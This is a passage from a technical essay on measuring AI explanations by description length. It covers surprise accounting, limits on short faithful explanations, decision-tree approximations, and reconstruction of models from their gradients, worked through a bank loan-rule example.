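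K(*f*) ≤ TS(*f*) + *k*

Here *k* is the length of a program that carries out the learner's procedure. The bound holds because the examples and the learner's procedure together form a program for *f*, so they cannot be shorter than the shortest such program. Since *k* is the same for every function, a function with no short program has no small teaching set.

They also found that knowing more can make a learner harder to teach, an effect they call interposition. A learner that has stored earlier programs can combine them into new short ones. Some of these may happen to fit the teacher's examples, so the teacher must add material to exclude them.

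Ferri and colleagues' method relies more heavily on an agreed order because it teaches individual programs, including different programs that compute the same function. No example can distinguish two such programs, so the learner can tell which one the teacher means only by knowing the order in which she assigns example sets. This is collusion by Goldman and Mathias's condition. The original method of Telle and colleagues satisfies the condition for avoiding collusion for functions that a program can compute within the time limit, because additional true examples never change the learner's answer.

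### Adding up surprise

A two-part code requires someone to write the rule down, which is difficult when the learner is a person or a neural network. Sequential coding, also called prequential coding, avoids this. The learner predicts each output before seeing it, pays for its surprise in bits, and then learns from the correct output. Over *n* outputs, the total is

L = Σ −log₂ *p*ₜ(*yₜ* | *xₜ*)

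where *p*ₜ is the learner's prediction after the first *t* − 1 outputs. An output that the learner was sure of costs nothing, one that it gave a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a confident mistake costs many bits.

An explanation can reduce this total. Subtracting the explanation's length from the reduction shows whether the explanation is worth including. The table gives the result for the plain loan rule and all 1,024 decisions.

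| Learner | Surprise without the rule | Surprise with the rule | Net saving after 16 bits for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every decision as a coin toss | 1,024 | 0 | 1,008 |
| Learns only how often the bank refuses | 562 | 0 | 546 |
| Considers all 59,049 rules equally likely at first | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The third learner updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The probabilities it assigns to the correct answers multiply to 1/59,049, the probability it gave the correct rule at the start, so its total surprise is log₂ 59,049 bits in any order of applicants. The explanation takes exactly as many bits as it saves this learner. If the test stops before the learner has eliminated every other rule, the explanation takes more bits than it saves.

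The explanation is still useful to such a learner, which can use the rule to predict every decision correctly from the start instead of only after some have surprised it. Simulation gain increases with this head start, but the net saving does not. An auditor who must judge a model before anyone uses it would reasonably read 16 bits of explanation to avoid 16 bits of surprise. The net saving instead measures how much an explanation contributes beyond what the learner would have worked out for itself.

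No published study appears to subtract an explanation's own length in this way, so the last column extends existing measures. *Rissanen Data Analysis* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) came close. It used 10,000 pairs of sentences that people had labelled by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair also came with marks on the important words and a written explanation. Ten types of model learned from growing portions of the data and predicted the next portion, and only the best predictor's surprise at each stage counted toward the total. Both the marks and the written explanations lowered that total, and the marks lowered it more.

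The labels came from people, so the experiment did not test explanations of an AI model. The learners also saw the explanation for each pair whose label they had to predict, which could leak the label. For example, one pair says that a man and a woman are dancing in a crowd and that they are dancing alone. Its explanation is "Being in a crowd means not alone."

Counting length would have reversed the result for the written explanations. Specifying one of three labels takes at most log₂ 3, or 1.6 bits, while that sentence would take about 30 bits even at one bit per letter. In a classification task, a sentence that applies to only one input can hardly ever save as many bits as it takes up, but a general explanation like the loan rule can, because the learner uses the same 16 bits for every applicant.

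Sequential coding also detects help that disappears by the end of training. Perez and colleagues gave question-answering models the answers to simpler subquestions. The answers helped most when the models were only moderately good at the task, and less as they improved. Some earlier studies had looked only at final performance and concluded that breaking questions down was of little use.

In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) applied sequential coding to explanations of actual models. They gave five language models questions along with passages that contradicted what the models had memorised, such as one placing a Welsh football club's headquarters in Ankara. Explanation methods then scored how much each word of the passage had influenced the answer. A small learner used the five highest scores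 to predict whether the model had answered from the passage or from memory.

Two methods helped the learner most. One removes words to see what changes, and the other, a new method called MechLight, takes its scores from a selected part of the network. On a related measure, the scores from these methods typically removed 17 to 20% of the uncertainty about the model's choice when a passage contradicted its memory, compared with about 9% for two widely used methods.

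MechLight's result may be partly due to leakage. The method selects one part of the network if the model answered from the passage and another if it answered from memory, and the learner has to predict which source the model used. The overall pattern of scores could therefore reveal the source, regardless of which words received which scores.

The total surprise also gives an idea of how much an explanation could reduce it. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) divides it into the surprise that would remain if the final model had made all the predictions, and the excess that arose because the learner was still learning. An explanation that took the learner straight to its final state would remove only the excess. Researchers also treat the excess as an estimate of the final model's description length. Yang, Shi and colleagues support this by proving that the expected excess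 is at least the description length of the trained weights when a network fits its training data almost perfectly.

### Information that a learner can use

Information theory in Claude Shannon's original sense ignores how hard it is to extract information. By this standard, a network's weights are a complete explanation even for a person, who can learn nothing useful from them. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), Xu, Zhao and colleagues define a version that depends on the learner. Let V be the set of predictors that the learner is able to use, and let H_V be the lowest average surprise that any of them can achieve. The usable information, or V-information, that *X* gives about *Y* is

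I_V(*X* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y* | *X*)

Suppose a learner can check only one feature of each loan applicant. Using only the bank's approval rate of one in eight, it has an average surprise of 0.54 bits per decision. The most useful feature to check is one of the three that determine the decision, and checking it lowers the average surprise to 0.41 bits. The ten features therefore contain 0.14 bits of usable information for this learner, and 0.54 bits for a learner that can combine three features.

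Suppose an explanation adds an eleventh item, "meets all the bank's requirements". It adds no information by Shannon's definition, because it follows from the other ten. But the limited learner can predict every decision from this item alone, so the learner's usable information rises from 0.14 to 0.54 bits. Usable information can therefore account for how an explanation helps someone who, in principle, already had all the facts.

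The eleventh item is also leakage, since it restates the bank's decision. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2023) address this problem in *REV*, which applies usable information to written reasons for an answer. They compare each reason with an empty one that merely combines the question and the answer into a statement. A reason's score is how much easier it makes the answer to predict than the empty one does.

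Usable information is less suited to general explanations. The definition uses the best predictor in V, which has already learned whatever a predictor of its kind could learn about the bank. Adding the loan rule would not improve its predictions, so the rule would score zero. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) avoids this problem for language models by replacing the set of predictors with one model whose weights stay fixed. It values the text in the model's prompt by how many bits the text cuts from the model's surprise. The fixed model may not have learned the loan rule, so an explanation of the rule can score well.

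### Describing the inside of a network

Researchers in interpretability, who study how networks compute their outputs, also use description length. One of their tools is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the numbers inside a network as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat the result as a message. If *L*₀ features out of *D* are active, and each has a strength that takes *B* bits, the message takes up to

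*L*₀(*B* + log₂ *D*) bits

Ayonrinde and colleagues calculated this for a published autoencoder for OpenAI's GPT-2, with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits for each strength. They got 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 bits for the network's own 768 numbers. A dictionary could instead have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one feature is ever active. They give 13,993 bits for this dictionary, apparently because they multiplied the two terms in the brackets. Their formula gives 2,006, so the autoencoder's description is still shorter, but by much less.

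The comparison favors the autoencoder in two ways, the first of which they acknowledge. First, the autoencoder reproduces only 93% of the variation in the original numbers, and a two-part code would need extra bits to encode the rest. Second, the receiver also needs the dictionary, which contains 25,000 × 768 numbers. At 8 bits per number, the dictionary takes up as many bits as the shorter messages save over about 39,000 tokens.

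Choosing features by description length can give a different result from the more common practice of keeping the number of active features low. Suppose two features are each present 10% of the time, independently of each other. An autoencoder could represent them as they are, or it could use three features: the first alone, the second alone, and both together. With three, an average of 0.19 features are active instead of 0.20, so the split is better by that measure. But it needs more bits, 0.954 instead of 0.938. If the two features usually occurred together, splitting would save bits as well.

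In a test on images of handwritten digits, the autoencoder with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes. Autoencoders with fewer active features had learned nearly whole digits, and those with more had learned small fragments. Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that people can understand each feature on its own, since a short description may not be readable. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) notes that researchers want a short description of the computation a network performs, and that a short description of the weights it uses is only a stand-in for that.

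The Alignment Research Center (ARC) applies a similar calculation to explanations of a network's behaviour. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) adds the surprise in the explanation to the surprise that remains after the explanation is given. Its worked example is a circuit of logic gates with eight yes/no inputs that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations.

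| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, the AND and OR gates are swapped between the halves | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs gives "true" three times out of four, so each "true" takes log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits, to encode instead of one bit. The full explanation shows that the two halves of the circuit always give opposite outputs, so one of them must be true.

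Under this accounting, ARC accepts a lookup table as an explanation of what a network has memorised if no other explanation has a lower total. For the loan model, it would accept a table for the 20 exceptions but not for the rest.

The 23 bits do not include a description of the circuit. Someone who has the circuit could run it on all 256 inputs and would need no explanation, so the remaining surprise only makes sense for an observer who reasons about the circuit without running it. Nobody can yet provide explanations of this kind for large networks. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by ARC's executive director, notes that analysing GPT-5.6's workings does not let anyone predict how often it will solve a simple class of mathematics problems. The post estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

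### Whether short rules are easy for people

If people learn short rules more easily than long ones, description length could help predict which explanations will work for them. Feldman (2000) tested this in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning*. He measured a rule's complexity as the total number of times features appear in its shortest formula. In the loan rule, three features appear once each, so its complexity is 3. "Approve people who have either a steady income or a car, but not both" has a complexity of 4, because each of its two features must appear twice.

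Participants studied examples that did and did not belong to a category, then sorted them from memory. Across 76 categories defined by three or four features, people made more errors as complexity increased. They also did better when few examples belonged to the category than when the same rule was reversed and most of them did, although reversing a rule does not change its complexity.

In *A note on the complexity of Boolean concepts*, Vigo (2006) found shorter formulas than some that Feldman had estimated to be the shortest. One affected rule, of the form "if the applicant has a steady income, look at debt; otherwise look at missed payments", has a corrected complexity of 4, the same as the either-or rule. But people learned the either-or rule more easily in an experiment by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961), so the corrected values no longer predict the order of difficulty that Feldman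 had set out to explain.

The order of difficulty depends on the conditions. In *Human learning of elemental category structures*, Kurtz, Levering and colleagues (2013) compared the either-or rule with a rule that requires any two of three features, which has a complexity of 5. Over eight experiments, the either-or rule was sometimes easier, sometimes about as hard and sometimes harder. They also found signs that putting the rule into words helps. Formula length is a reasonable first guess at how hard a rule will be for a person, but how people approach the task can matter more than a difference of one or two features.

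## How short a complete explanation can be

The loan model with 20 exceptions takes about 165 bits to describe in full, and the rule accounts for only 16 of them. A more efficient code might lower the total, but only to a certain limit. Researchers have recently used such limits in theorems to argue that no short explanation can convey everything about a complex AI model, and some of them conclude that regulators should stop hoping for one. Whether this conclusion follows depends on what "everything" means in each theorem.

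### Anything simpler than the model is wrong somewhere

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function *f*, written K(*f*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A program can exploit any computable pattern, whereas the earlier code for the loan model suits only one kind of rule. Switching programming languages changes K(*f*) by at most the length of a translator between them, which doesn't depend on *f*. That difference hardly matters for a large model, but it could exceed the whole description of the loan model, so the loan figures below use the earlier code.

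Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function *g* that stands in for the target model *f*. If K(*g*) is smaller than K(*f*), the two must differ on at least one input. The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose *g* agrees with *f* on every input.
2. The shortest program for *g* then also computes *f*.
3. So K(*f*) is at most K(*g*), which contradicts the assumption that *g* is simpler.

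The argument assumes nothing about how the model works or what form the explanation takes, as long as the explanation determines what to predict for every input. Because the assumptions are so weak, its conclusion is weak too. A single differing input is enough to satisfy the theorem. The theorem also compares the explanation with the shortest program that behaves like the model, not with the model's size. A network with a billion weights might compute only the plain loan rule, and 16 bits would then explain its behaviour completely.

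### Agreement on the inputs that occur

Rao distinguishes the worst-case error, which is the largest disagreement on any input, from the expected error, which is the average disagreement over the inputs that occur in practice. For yes/no decisions, the worst-case error is 1 whether one decision differs or a thousand do. Simulation accuracy corresponds to the expected error, so an explanation with an expected error of 2% gives an accuracy of 98%.

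Rao also states that no explanation simpler than the model can have an expected error of zero. This is true of yes/no models if every input has some chance of occurring. If some inputs never occur, the proof fails. Rao takes a simpler function that matches the model on every input that does occur, and argues that this function plus corrections for the other inputs would describe the model in fewer bits than the model's shortest program. But this leaves out the length of the corrections.

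The loan model gives a counterexample. Suppose the 20 exceptions are all combinations of features that no real applicant has. The 16-bit rule then predicts every decision the bank will ever make, although a complete description still takes 165 bits. The 149 bits for the exceptions are the corrections that the proof leaves out. Language models also have many inputs that never come up, because they respond to strings of characters that nobody will ever type.

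Even when every input occurs, a model's complexity does not determine how well a short explanation does on average. In *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, Vereshchagin and Vitányi studied how many bits it takes to match all but a given share of one particular string. They found that the curve relating bits to errors can take many different shapes. Their result applies here because a model's list of decisions is such a string.

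Suppose another bank uses seven of the ten features to sort applicants into 128 groups, then decides each group's applications with a single coin toss. Describing this model takes 135 bits, 128 for the tosses and 7 to name the features, which is fewer than the loan model with exceptions needs. Yet a learner given the best 16-bit message typically predicts only about 70% of this bank's decisions correctly, compared with 98% for the loan model.

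Rao's theorem on random functions is meant to show that some models are hard to explain even on average. It states that, for almost every yes/no function of *n* features, any explanation shorter than roughly 2ⁿ − *n* bits is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. This length limit is too high, because a shorter explanation can list three-quarters of the outputs and guess the rest, which makes it wrong on only about an eighth of inputs. The proof works for explanations of up to about 0.18 · 2ⁿ bits, which for ten features is roughly 180 bits instead of more than 1,000. The weaker result still shows that a model without any pattern has no good short summary.

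### More input features

Many models output a number, such as the risk that a borrower will default. Rao considers models that are Lipschitz, meaning that moving the input by some distance changes the output by at most *L* times that distance. Such a model has a simple approximate description. Let each of *d* features range from 0 to 1, cut the space of inputs into *m* steps along each side, and state the model's output at the centre of each of the *m*ᵈ cells. No input is further than √*d*/(2*m*) from the centre of its cell, so the error is at most *L*√*d*/(2*m*). To keep it below δ, the description needs

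*m* ≥ *L*√*d* / (2δ)

With *L* = 1 and δ = 0.1, two features need 8 steps per side, or 64 cells. Ten features need 16 steps per side, or about 1.1 trillion cells.

Rao concludes that the length of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of features, but the construction only shows that this length is enough, and a shorter description may exist. For example, a model that always outputs 0.5 is Lipschitz and takes a few bits to describe, however many features it has. This model also contradicts Rao's lower bound, which is supposed to hold for every Lipschitz model. Even if the bound were right, it would require only about *d* · log₂(*L*/δ) bits, which is 33 for the ten-feature example.

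A counting argument supports a weaker claim, that explanation length must grow exponentially with the number of features for the hardest Lipschitz functions. Dividing each side of the ten-dimensional space into four gives about a million cells. A function can have either a peak of height 0.125 or an equally deep dip in the middle of each cell, and every function built this way is Lipschitz with *L* = 1. Any two of these functions differ by 0.25 somewhere, so no explanation can be within 0.1 of both. Each function therefore needs its own explanation, and most of these explanations need about a million bits. With two features, 16 bits are enough to tell all such functions apart. This argument does not show that trained models are among the hardest functions.

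The inputs that occur may also vary in fewer ways than they have features. In Rao's example, data with 1,000 features lie close to a 10-dimensional surface, so the exponent in the upper bound is 10 instead of 1,000.

A local explanation only has to be right near one input, so it never needs more bits than a global one, which also works there. Rao also claims that, within a distance *r* of the input, the local explanation's length grows only with the logarithm of *Lr*/δ. This holds for distances up to δ/*L*, because the model's output changes so little that stating the output at that input is enough. For larger distances, the proof divides the neighbourhood into smaller regions but does not count the bits needed to state the output in each.

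Local explanations of this kind are short mainly because they cover so little. In the example with δ = 0.1, one number is accurate within a distance of 0.1 but may be inaccurate beyond it. A learner who must predict the model everywhere may need a separate number for each neighbourhood, which brings back the long list of cells.

### Complex outputs that a model predicts well

Rao's argument is about models that always give the same output for the same input, whereas language models usually choose their outputs partly at random. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a limit that covers both. Let *Q*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model outputs *y* when given *x*, and let ℓ be the length of the explanation in bits. C(*y* | *x*), the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces *y* when given *x*. Then

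−log₂ *Q*(*y* | *x*) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(*y* | *x*) + *c*

The first term, the log-perplexity, is the total surprise in sequential coding. Its average is low when the model gives high probability to the right outputs, so Suzuki and Wang use it to measure performance. The constant *c* may be negative, but it is the same for every model and input. The inequality means that log-perplexity plus explanation length must be at least the complexity of the output, apart from small terms. It also holds on average over the inputs and right outputs that occur.

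The argument essentially uses a two-part code. Alice wants to send *y* to Bob, who already has *x*. She sends the explanation, from which Bob can calculate *Q*, and then a code word for *y*, which takes about −log₂ *Q*(*y* | *x*) bits. The logarithmic term accounts for the extra bits that mark where the explanation ends. Her message and a fixed decoding program together form a program that produces *y* from *x*, so their combined length is at least that of the shortest such program.

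The argument requires the explanation to be "completely faithful", meaning that a fixed computer program can compute the probability of every possible output from it, to any precision. A rule that is right for 98% of applicants would not qualify. Suzuki and Wang's proof uses only one necessary condition for interpretability, that the explanation is short enough for a person to read. They do not define interpretability itself. A small language model with 7 billion weights takes up 56 billion bits at 8 bits per weight. They estimate that a person reading nonstop would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the weights would take 14 years.

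Suzuki and Wang conclude that an explanation of a model that performs well in a complex environment cannot be both interpretable and completely faithful. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness.

However, the inequality does not require a long explanation when the right output is unpredictable. Suppose the output is the result of 1,000 fresh coin tosses. Its complexity is nearly always close to 1,000 bits, but no model can predict it, so the log-perplexity alone is already 1,000 bits, and "Every toss is fair" is a complete explanation.

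A long explanation is necessary only when the outputs are complex and the model still predicts them well. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) points out that these conditions can occur together, since a source that sends one of two messages has an average surprise of at most one bit, however complex the messages are. For example, a model might recite a town's telephone directory without error whenever someone asks for it. If the directory contains 100,000 bits of patternless numbers, the log-perplexity is zero, but a complete explanation needs about 100,000 bits because it has to contain the numbers.

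The inequality also never requires an explanation of the model's behaviour on one input to be much longer than the output, because any output can serve as its own description, so C(*y* | *x*) is never much more than the length of *y*. For a yes/no model it requires nothing, since "print yes" is a very short program. For a chatbot, it requires at most about the length of an answer, which users read anyway. Suzuki and Wang extend the result to the whole model: a global explanation must be at least about as long as the longest explanation for a single input. This minimum is usually far below the billions of bits that nobody can read.

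We get a stronger version by treating a long list of questions as one input and all the answers as one output. Alice can then encode every answer in a single explanation. For the loan model with exceptions, the 1,024 decisions together form one output. Because the model makes no random choices, a complete explanation must be about as long as the shortest description of that output. This leads back to Rao's result. For a language model, that length could be enormous, but nobody has measured it.

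Suzuki and Wang also prove a result that favours short explanations. The exact probabilities in an environment can be arbitrarily complex while a model with a short, complete explanation performs almost as well as any model could. Their construction starts from a simple set of probabilities and shifts a tiny amount of probability from one output to another. The exact size of the shift takes very many bits to describe, but a model that ignores it performs almost as well as one that includes it.

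### Approximating a model with a small decision tree

In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) allow errors from the start. Their explanations are decision trees built from a fixed set of simple tests, and they measure a tree by its depth, the largest number of tests it applies to any input. They ask whether trees of limited depth can make the average error as low as we like, however the inputs are distributed.

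Their main example is a model that says "yes" inside a disc and "no" outside it.

| Tests allowed | Where inputs can fall | What trees can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical lines | Anywhere | For some mixes of inputs, the error cannot go below a certain level |
| Any straight lines | Anywhere | Any accuracy, but no limit on depth works for every mix of inputs |
| Any straight lines | Anywhere except a ring just outside the disc | No errors, with one fixed depth for every mix of inputs |

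In the second case, inputs can lie ever closer to the edge of the disc, so a tree needs more and more lines to follow the curve. The ring in the third case prevents this, because a polygon surrounding the disc can fit within the ring. Eight lines are enough if the ring's width is 10% of the disc's radius, and 23 are enough if it is 1%.

Bressan and colleagues prove that every yes/no model falls into one of these three cases, provided that the stock of tests has a finite VC dimension. There are no intermediate cases in which the depth grows slowly as the permitted error shrinks. If trees of some fixed depth can beat a coin toss by a fixed margin for every mix of inputs, then trees of some larger fixed depth can reach any accuracy. They prove this by combining shallow trees into a majority vote, showing that a fixed number of trees is enough, and chaining those trees into a single tree. When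 the VC dimension is infinite, the depth grows at most with the logarithm of one over the error, but they leave open whether a fixed depth is enough.

The fixed depth in the theorem may be too large for a person to follow. Any loan model with ten yes/no features belongs to the third case, because a tree that tests all ten features is always exact. Such a tree can have 1,024 end points, which makes it a lookup table. The plain loan rule needs only three tests. Depth also doesn't measure the length of each test, and the best tree may change when the mix of inputs changes.

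In the first case, an explanation that can mention only an applicant's car and savings account will never closely match the loan rule, however long it is, because its vocabulary is too limited.

### From the theorems to regulation

Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible error at once. This conclusion needs two premises beyond the basic theorem.

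Unrestricted capabilities do not require unlimited complexity. For example, a short program could play chess perfectly by examining every possible continuation to the end of the game, although no computer could finish the calculation.

The other premise is that any simpler explanation of a sufficiently complex model has more error than a regulator would call negligible. Rao's lower bound on that error is the smallest possible difference between two outputs, which does not grow with the model's complexity. The bound is 0.0001 for a model that outputs probabilities to four decimal places. It reaches 1, the maximum error, for yes/no decisions, but only because worst-case error is the same for one wrong prediction as for a thousand.

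The 16-bit rule for the loan model with 20 exceptions is simpler than the model, so by the theorem it must differ from the model somewhere. It still matches the model's decision for 98.0% of applicants. A regulator who asked for 95% agreement could get it from an explanation that only names three features.

High average accuracy can hide the most important errors, though. Suppose all 20 exceptions are applicants the model refuses even though they meet the bank's three requirements. The rule is still right for 98.0% of all applicants, yet the bank turns away 20 of the 128 people who qualify, or about 16%. An auditor looking for unfair refusals would learn nothing about them from the rule. If these exceptions later made up half of all applications, the rule's accuracy would fall to 50%. Safety testers face a more extreme version of this problem when a model behaves well except on a few inputs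 that an attacker can find and repeat.

Another remedy is to add "there are 20 exceptions", which takes about 10 bits and lets the auditor know that the rule does not cover everything. If she is responsible for only 64 of the possible applicants, and one of them is an exception, then the rule, the number of exceptions and the position of that one take about 28 bits and form a complete explanation for her purposes. Rao recommends setting standards of this sort for each purpose, specifying the relevant inputs, the tolerable error and the maximum length of the explanation.

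Exceptions may also follow a pattern. If the model refuses every qualified applicant with two other particular features, a second 16-bit rule describes all 32 exceptions. Systematic discrimination is likely to follow such a pattern, so reporting it may take few bits even when it affects many people.

The bank could also drop the exceptions and use the rule itself. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that a simpler model can have a complete explanation if users accept its poorer performance. More broadly, they advise designing AI governance on the assumption that explanations are never completely faithful. That is sensible for today's large language models, whose weights nobody can summarise exactly, but a regulator would still have to decide how much unfaithfulness to accept.

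The theorems also do not show that existing laws demand the impossible. Rao suggests that Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act may contain a contradiction, because it requires high-risk systems to be both accurate and transparent enough for users to interpret their output. But "sufficient transparency" is a much weaker requirement than agreement on every input.

### Complexity that nobody can calculate

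A regulator could not use Kolmogorov complexity as a test, because no program can calculate it for every function. Finding a short program that behaves like a model proves that the model's complexity is at most the length of that program, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. The same applies to the shortest explanation with a given error.

Researchers sometimes use the size of a compressed file to estimate complexity, as *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data* does for lossy compression and denoising. This estimate can be too high but never too low. For example, an ordinary compression program finds no pattern in the digits of π, but a short program can print as many of them as we like. Compressing a network's weights has the added drawback that many different sets of weights compute the same function. Suzuki and Wang see little hope of calculating their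 own measure in practice. They hypothesize that no short program could match large language models, based mainly on the failure of earlier, smaller systems.

Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how long a program takes to run, which matters a lot to a learner. "Examine every continuation and choose the move with the best guaranteed result" is a short and complete explanation of a perfect chess player, but no person or computer could use it to predict the player's first move. Rao equates a function's Kolmogorov complexity with the least mental effort needed to understand it, but here the complexity is low and the effort would be enormous.

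A limit on running time can only make the shortest usable explanation longer, so the lower bounds still hold for learners with limited time. The explanation such a learner needs could be far longer than those bounds. For example, a person who wanted to predict the perfect player's openings would need a long list of positions and moves, even though every entry follows from that one sentence. Suzuki and Wang leave limits on running time and explanations that are only partly faithful to future work.

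## What a local explanation adds to an example

Most widely used explanation methods explain one output at a time rather than the whole model. A learner who receives such a local explanation also sees the input and output it belongs to, so the explanation adds content to one labelled example. It helps the learner to the extent that it removes functions from the version space that the example alone would leave in.

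Four kinds of local explanation are common:

- A gradient lists how fast the output changes as each feature changes.
- SHAP values divide the difference between this output and the model's average output among the features.
- An anchor is a rule that the input satisfies, together with its precision, which is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same output.
- A counterfactual is another input, preferably a similar one, that gets a different output.

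### One refused applicant

Suppose the bank refuses an applicant who has none of the ten features, and the learner considers the same 59,049 rules as before. Gradients don't apply here because they require features that vary continuously, but the other three methods do.

| What the learner receives | Rules left |
|---|---|
| The refusal alone | 58,025 |
| An anchor: the bank refuses everyone without a steady income | 19,683 |
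| A counterfactual: the bank approves someone with only a steady income, no missed payments and low debt | 896 |
| The same counterfactual, with a guarantee that no approved applicant is more similar | 128 |
| SHAP values: −1/24 for each of the three deciding features, 0 for the other seven | 1 |

To calculate the SHAP values, a program starts from the average approval rate of 1/8 and fixes the features at the applicant's values one at a time, in every possible order. The rate drops to zero as soon as the program fixes one of the three deciding features. Each of the three comes before the other two in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of −1/8. Under any of the 59,049 rules, this applicant would get a negative value for a feature the bank requires, a positive value for one it forbids and zero for one it ignores. One example with these values is therefore enough to identify the rule,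 whereas five were needed without an explanation.

A learner that considers every function possible gains much less. For this learner, the counterfactual settles one more decision. The guarantee of similarity settles another 55, because it means the bank must also refuse everyone who has only one or two of the ten features. The learner still cannot predict the other 967 decisions.

### Reconstructing a model from its gradients

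Gradients are most useful for linear models. Suppose a bank computes a credit score *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b* from ten numerical features. The learner has to find ten weights and the offset *b*. Each output provides one equation, so the learner needs outputs for 11 applicants, or *d* + 1 in general for *d* features. But the gradient of this model is *w*, so one gradient and one output determine the function.

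Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this to networks with one hidden layer of *h* ReLU units. Their method has three steps:

1. Each unit switches on or off at a flat boundary. Between boundaries the network is linear, so its gradient is constant there.
2. The method picks a random line through the input space and keeps halving a stretch of it until it finds two nearby points with different gradients. The difference between the gradients gives the weights of the unit that switched, except for their sign. The method repeats this for every unit.
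3. It then finds the signs by solving 2*h* equations based on the network's outputs.

The number of queries grows as *h* log *h*, where *h* is the number of hidden units, and doesn't depend on the number of features, *d*. Using outputs alone would take at least about *d* times *h* queries. The proof assumes that no unit's weights are a combination of the other units' weights, which rules out networks with more hidden units than features.

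Milli and colleagues also trained copies of larger networks, using the original networks' gradients and outputs. For a convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries, compared with 1,000 when it saw only outputs. For a similar network that classifies colour photographs, the copy needed 100 queries instead of 10,000. For two deeper networks, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Accuracy here means how often the copy gave the true answer, which is not quite the same as simulation accuracy.

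Counting queries exaggerates how much gradients reduce the material a learner needs, as it does for networks that reveal every layer's output. For images of 784 pixels, 10 gradients contain at least 7,840 numbers, while 1,000 outputs of ten numbers each contain 10,000. The number of queries matters to a company that charges per query or wants to keep its model secret, but a person who has to read the material will not benefit much from fewer queries.

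More recent attacks use other kinds of explanation. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, describes one that recovers decision trees exactly from their predictions and counterfactuals. In many settings, this attack needs orders of magnitude fewer queries than an earlier one.

### When an explanation is informative

These reconstructions work because the learner knows that the target belongs to a limited class, such as linear models or networks of a certain size. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, examine what a local explanation adds when the learner knows less. For a target model *f* and an input *x*₀, they compare two version spaces:

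*H*_predict = { *g* in *H* : *g*(*x*₀) = *f*(*x*₀) }

*H*_explain = { *g* in *H*_predict : the explanation of *f* at *x*₀ is also correct for *g* }

An explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one function, making *H*_explain smaller than *H*_predict. This is a very low standard. A decision tree's output is constant between its cuts, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient at *x*₀ is zero rules out only trees with a cut exactly through *x*₀. Moving such a cut slightly gives a tree that makes practically the same predictions but that the learner cannot rule out.

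Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation informative only if it restricts predictions. Suppose we draw *n* inputs at random and list each function's outputs on them. The explanation is informative if there is some chance that a function in *H*_predict produces a list that no function in *H*_explain can produce. A method is fully uninformative for a class if its explanations are never informative for any target or any *n*, except perhaps at a negligible set of points *x*₀. For the bank's ten yes/no features, every non-trivial explanation is informative, because a large enough sample can include all 1,024 applicants. The two definitions differ when features vary continuously.

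Here is a proof that gradients are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions. Given any function *g* in this class with the right output at *x*₀, and any random sample, we can draw a ball around *x*₀ that is too small to contain any of the sampled inputs. Near the centre of the ball, we replace *g* with the target *f*, and we join the two smoothly before the edge. The new function has the gradient that the learner was given, but its outputs on the sample are still those of *g*, so the gradient rules out none of the possible lists of outputs.

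A limit on how steep the functions can be does not help. If the gradient of *g* at *x*₀ has to change by *v*, we can add a ripple

(1/*k*) sin(*k* *v*·(*x* − *x*₀))

that fades out before it reaches the sampled inputs. The ripple is never higher than 1/*k*, but its gradient at *x*₀ is *v* however large *k* is. The same idea undermines the example of the linear credit score. If the score may deviate from a straight line by even a millionth of a point, its gradient at one input becomes uninformative. Outputs are more robust, because 11 well-spaced ones would still determine such a score almost exactly.

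### What each method leaves open

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for all four kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | Fully uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions, even with a limit on steepness; all polynomials | functions whose gradients are bounded and change at a limited rate; polynomials of limited degree with bounded coefficients |
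| SHAP values | decision trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with 100% precision | – | trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | trees of any depth; all continuous functions | trees of limited depth; functions of limited steepness, if the learner also gets the counterfactual's score |
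| Closest counterfactual | – | trees of any depth; all continuous functions |

For gradients, the missing assumption is a limit on curvature. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, then

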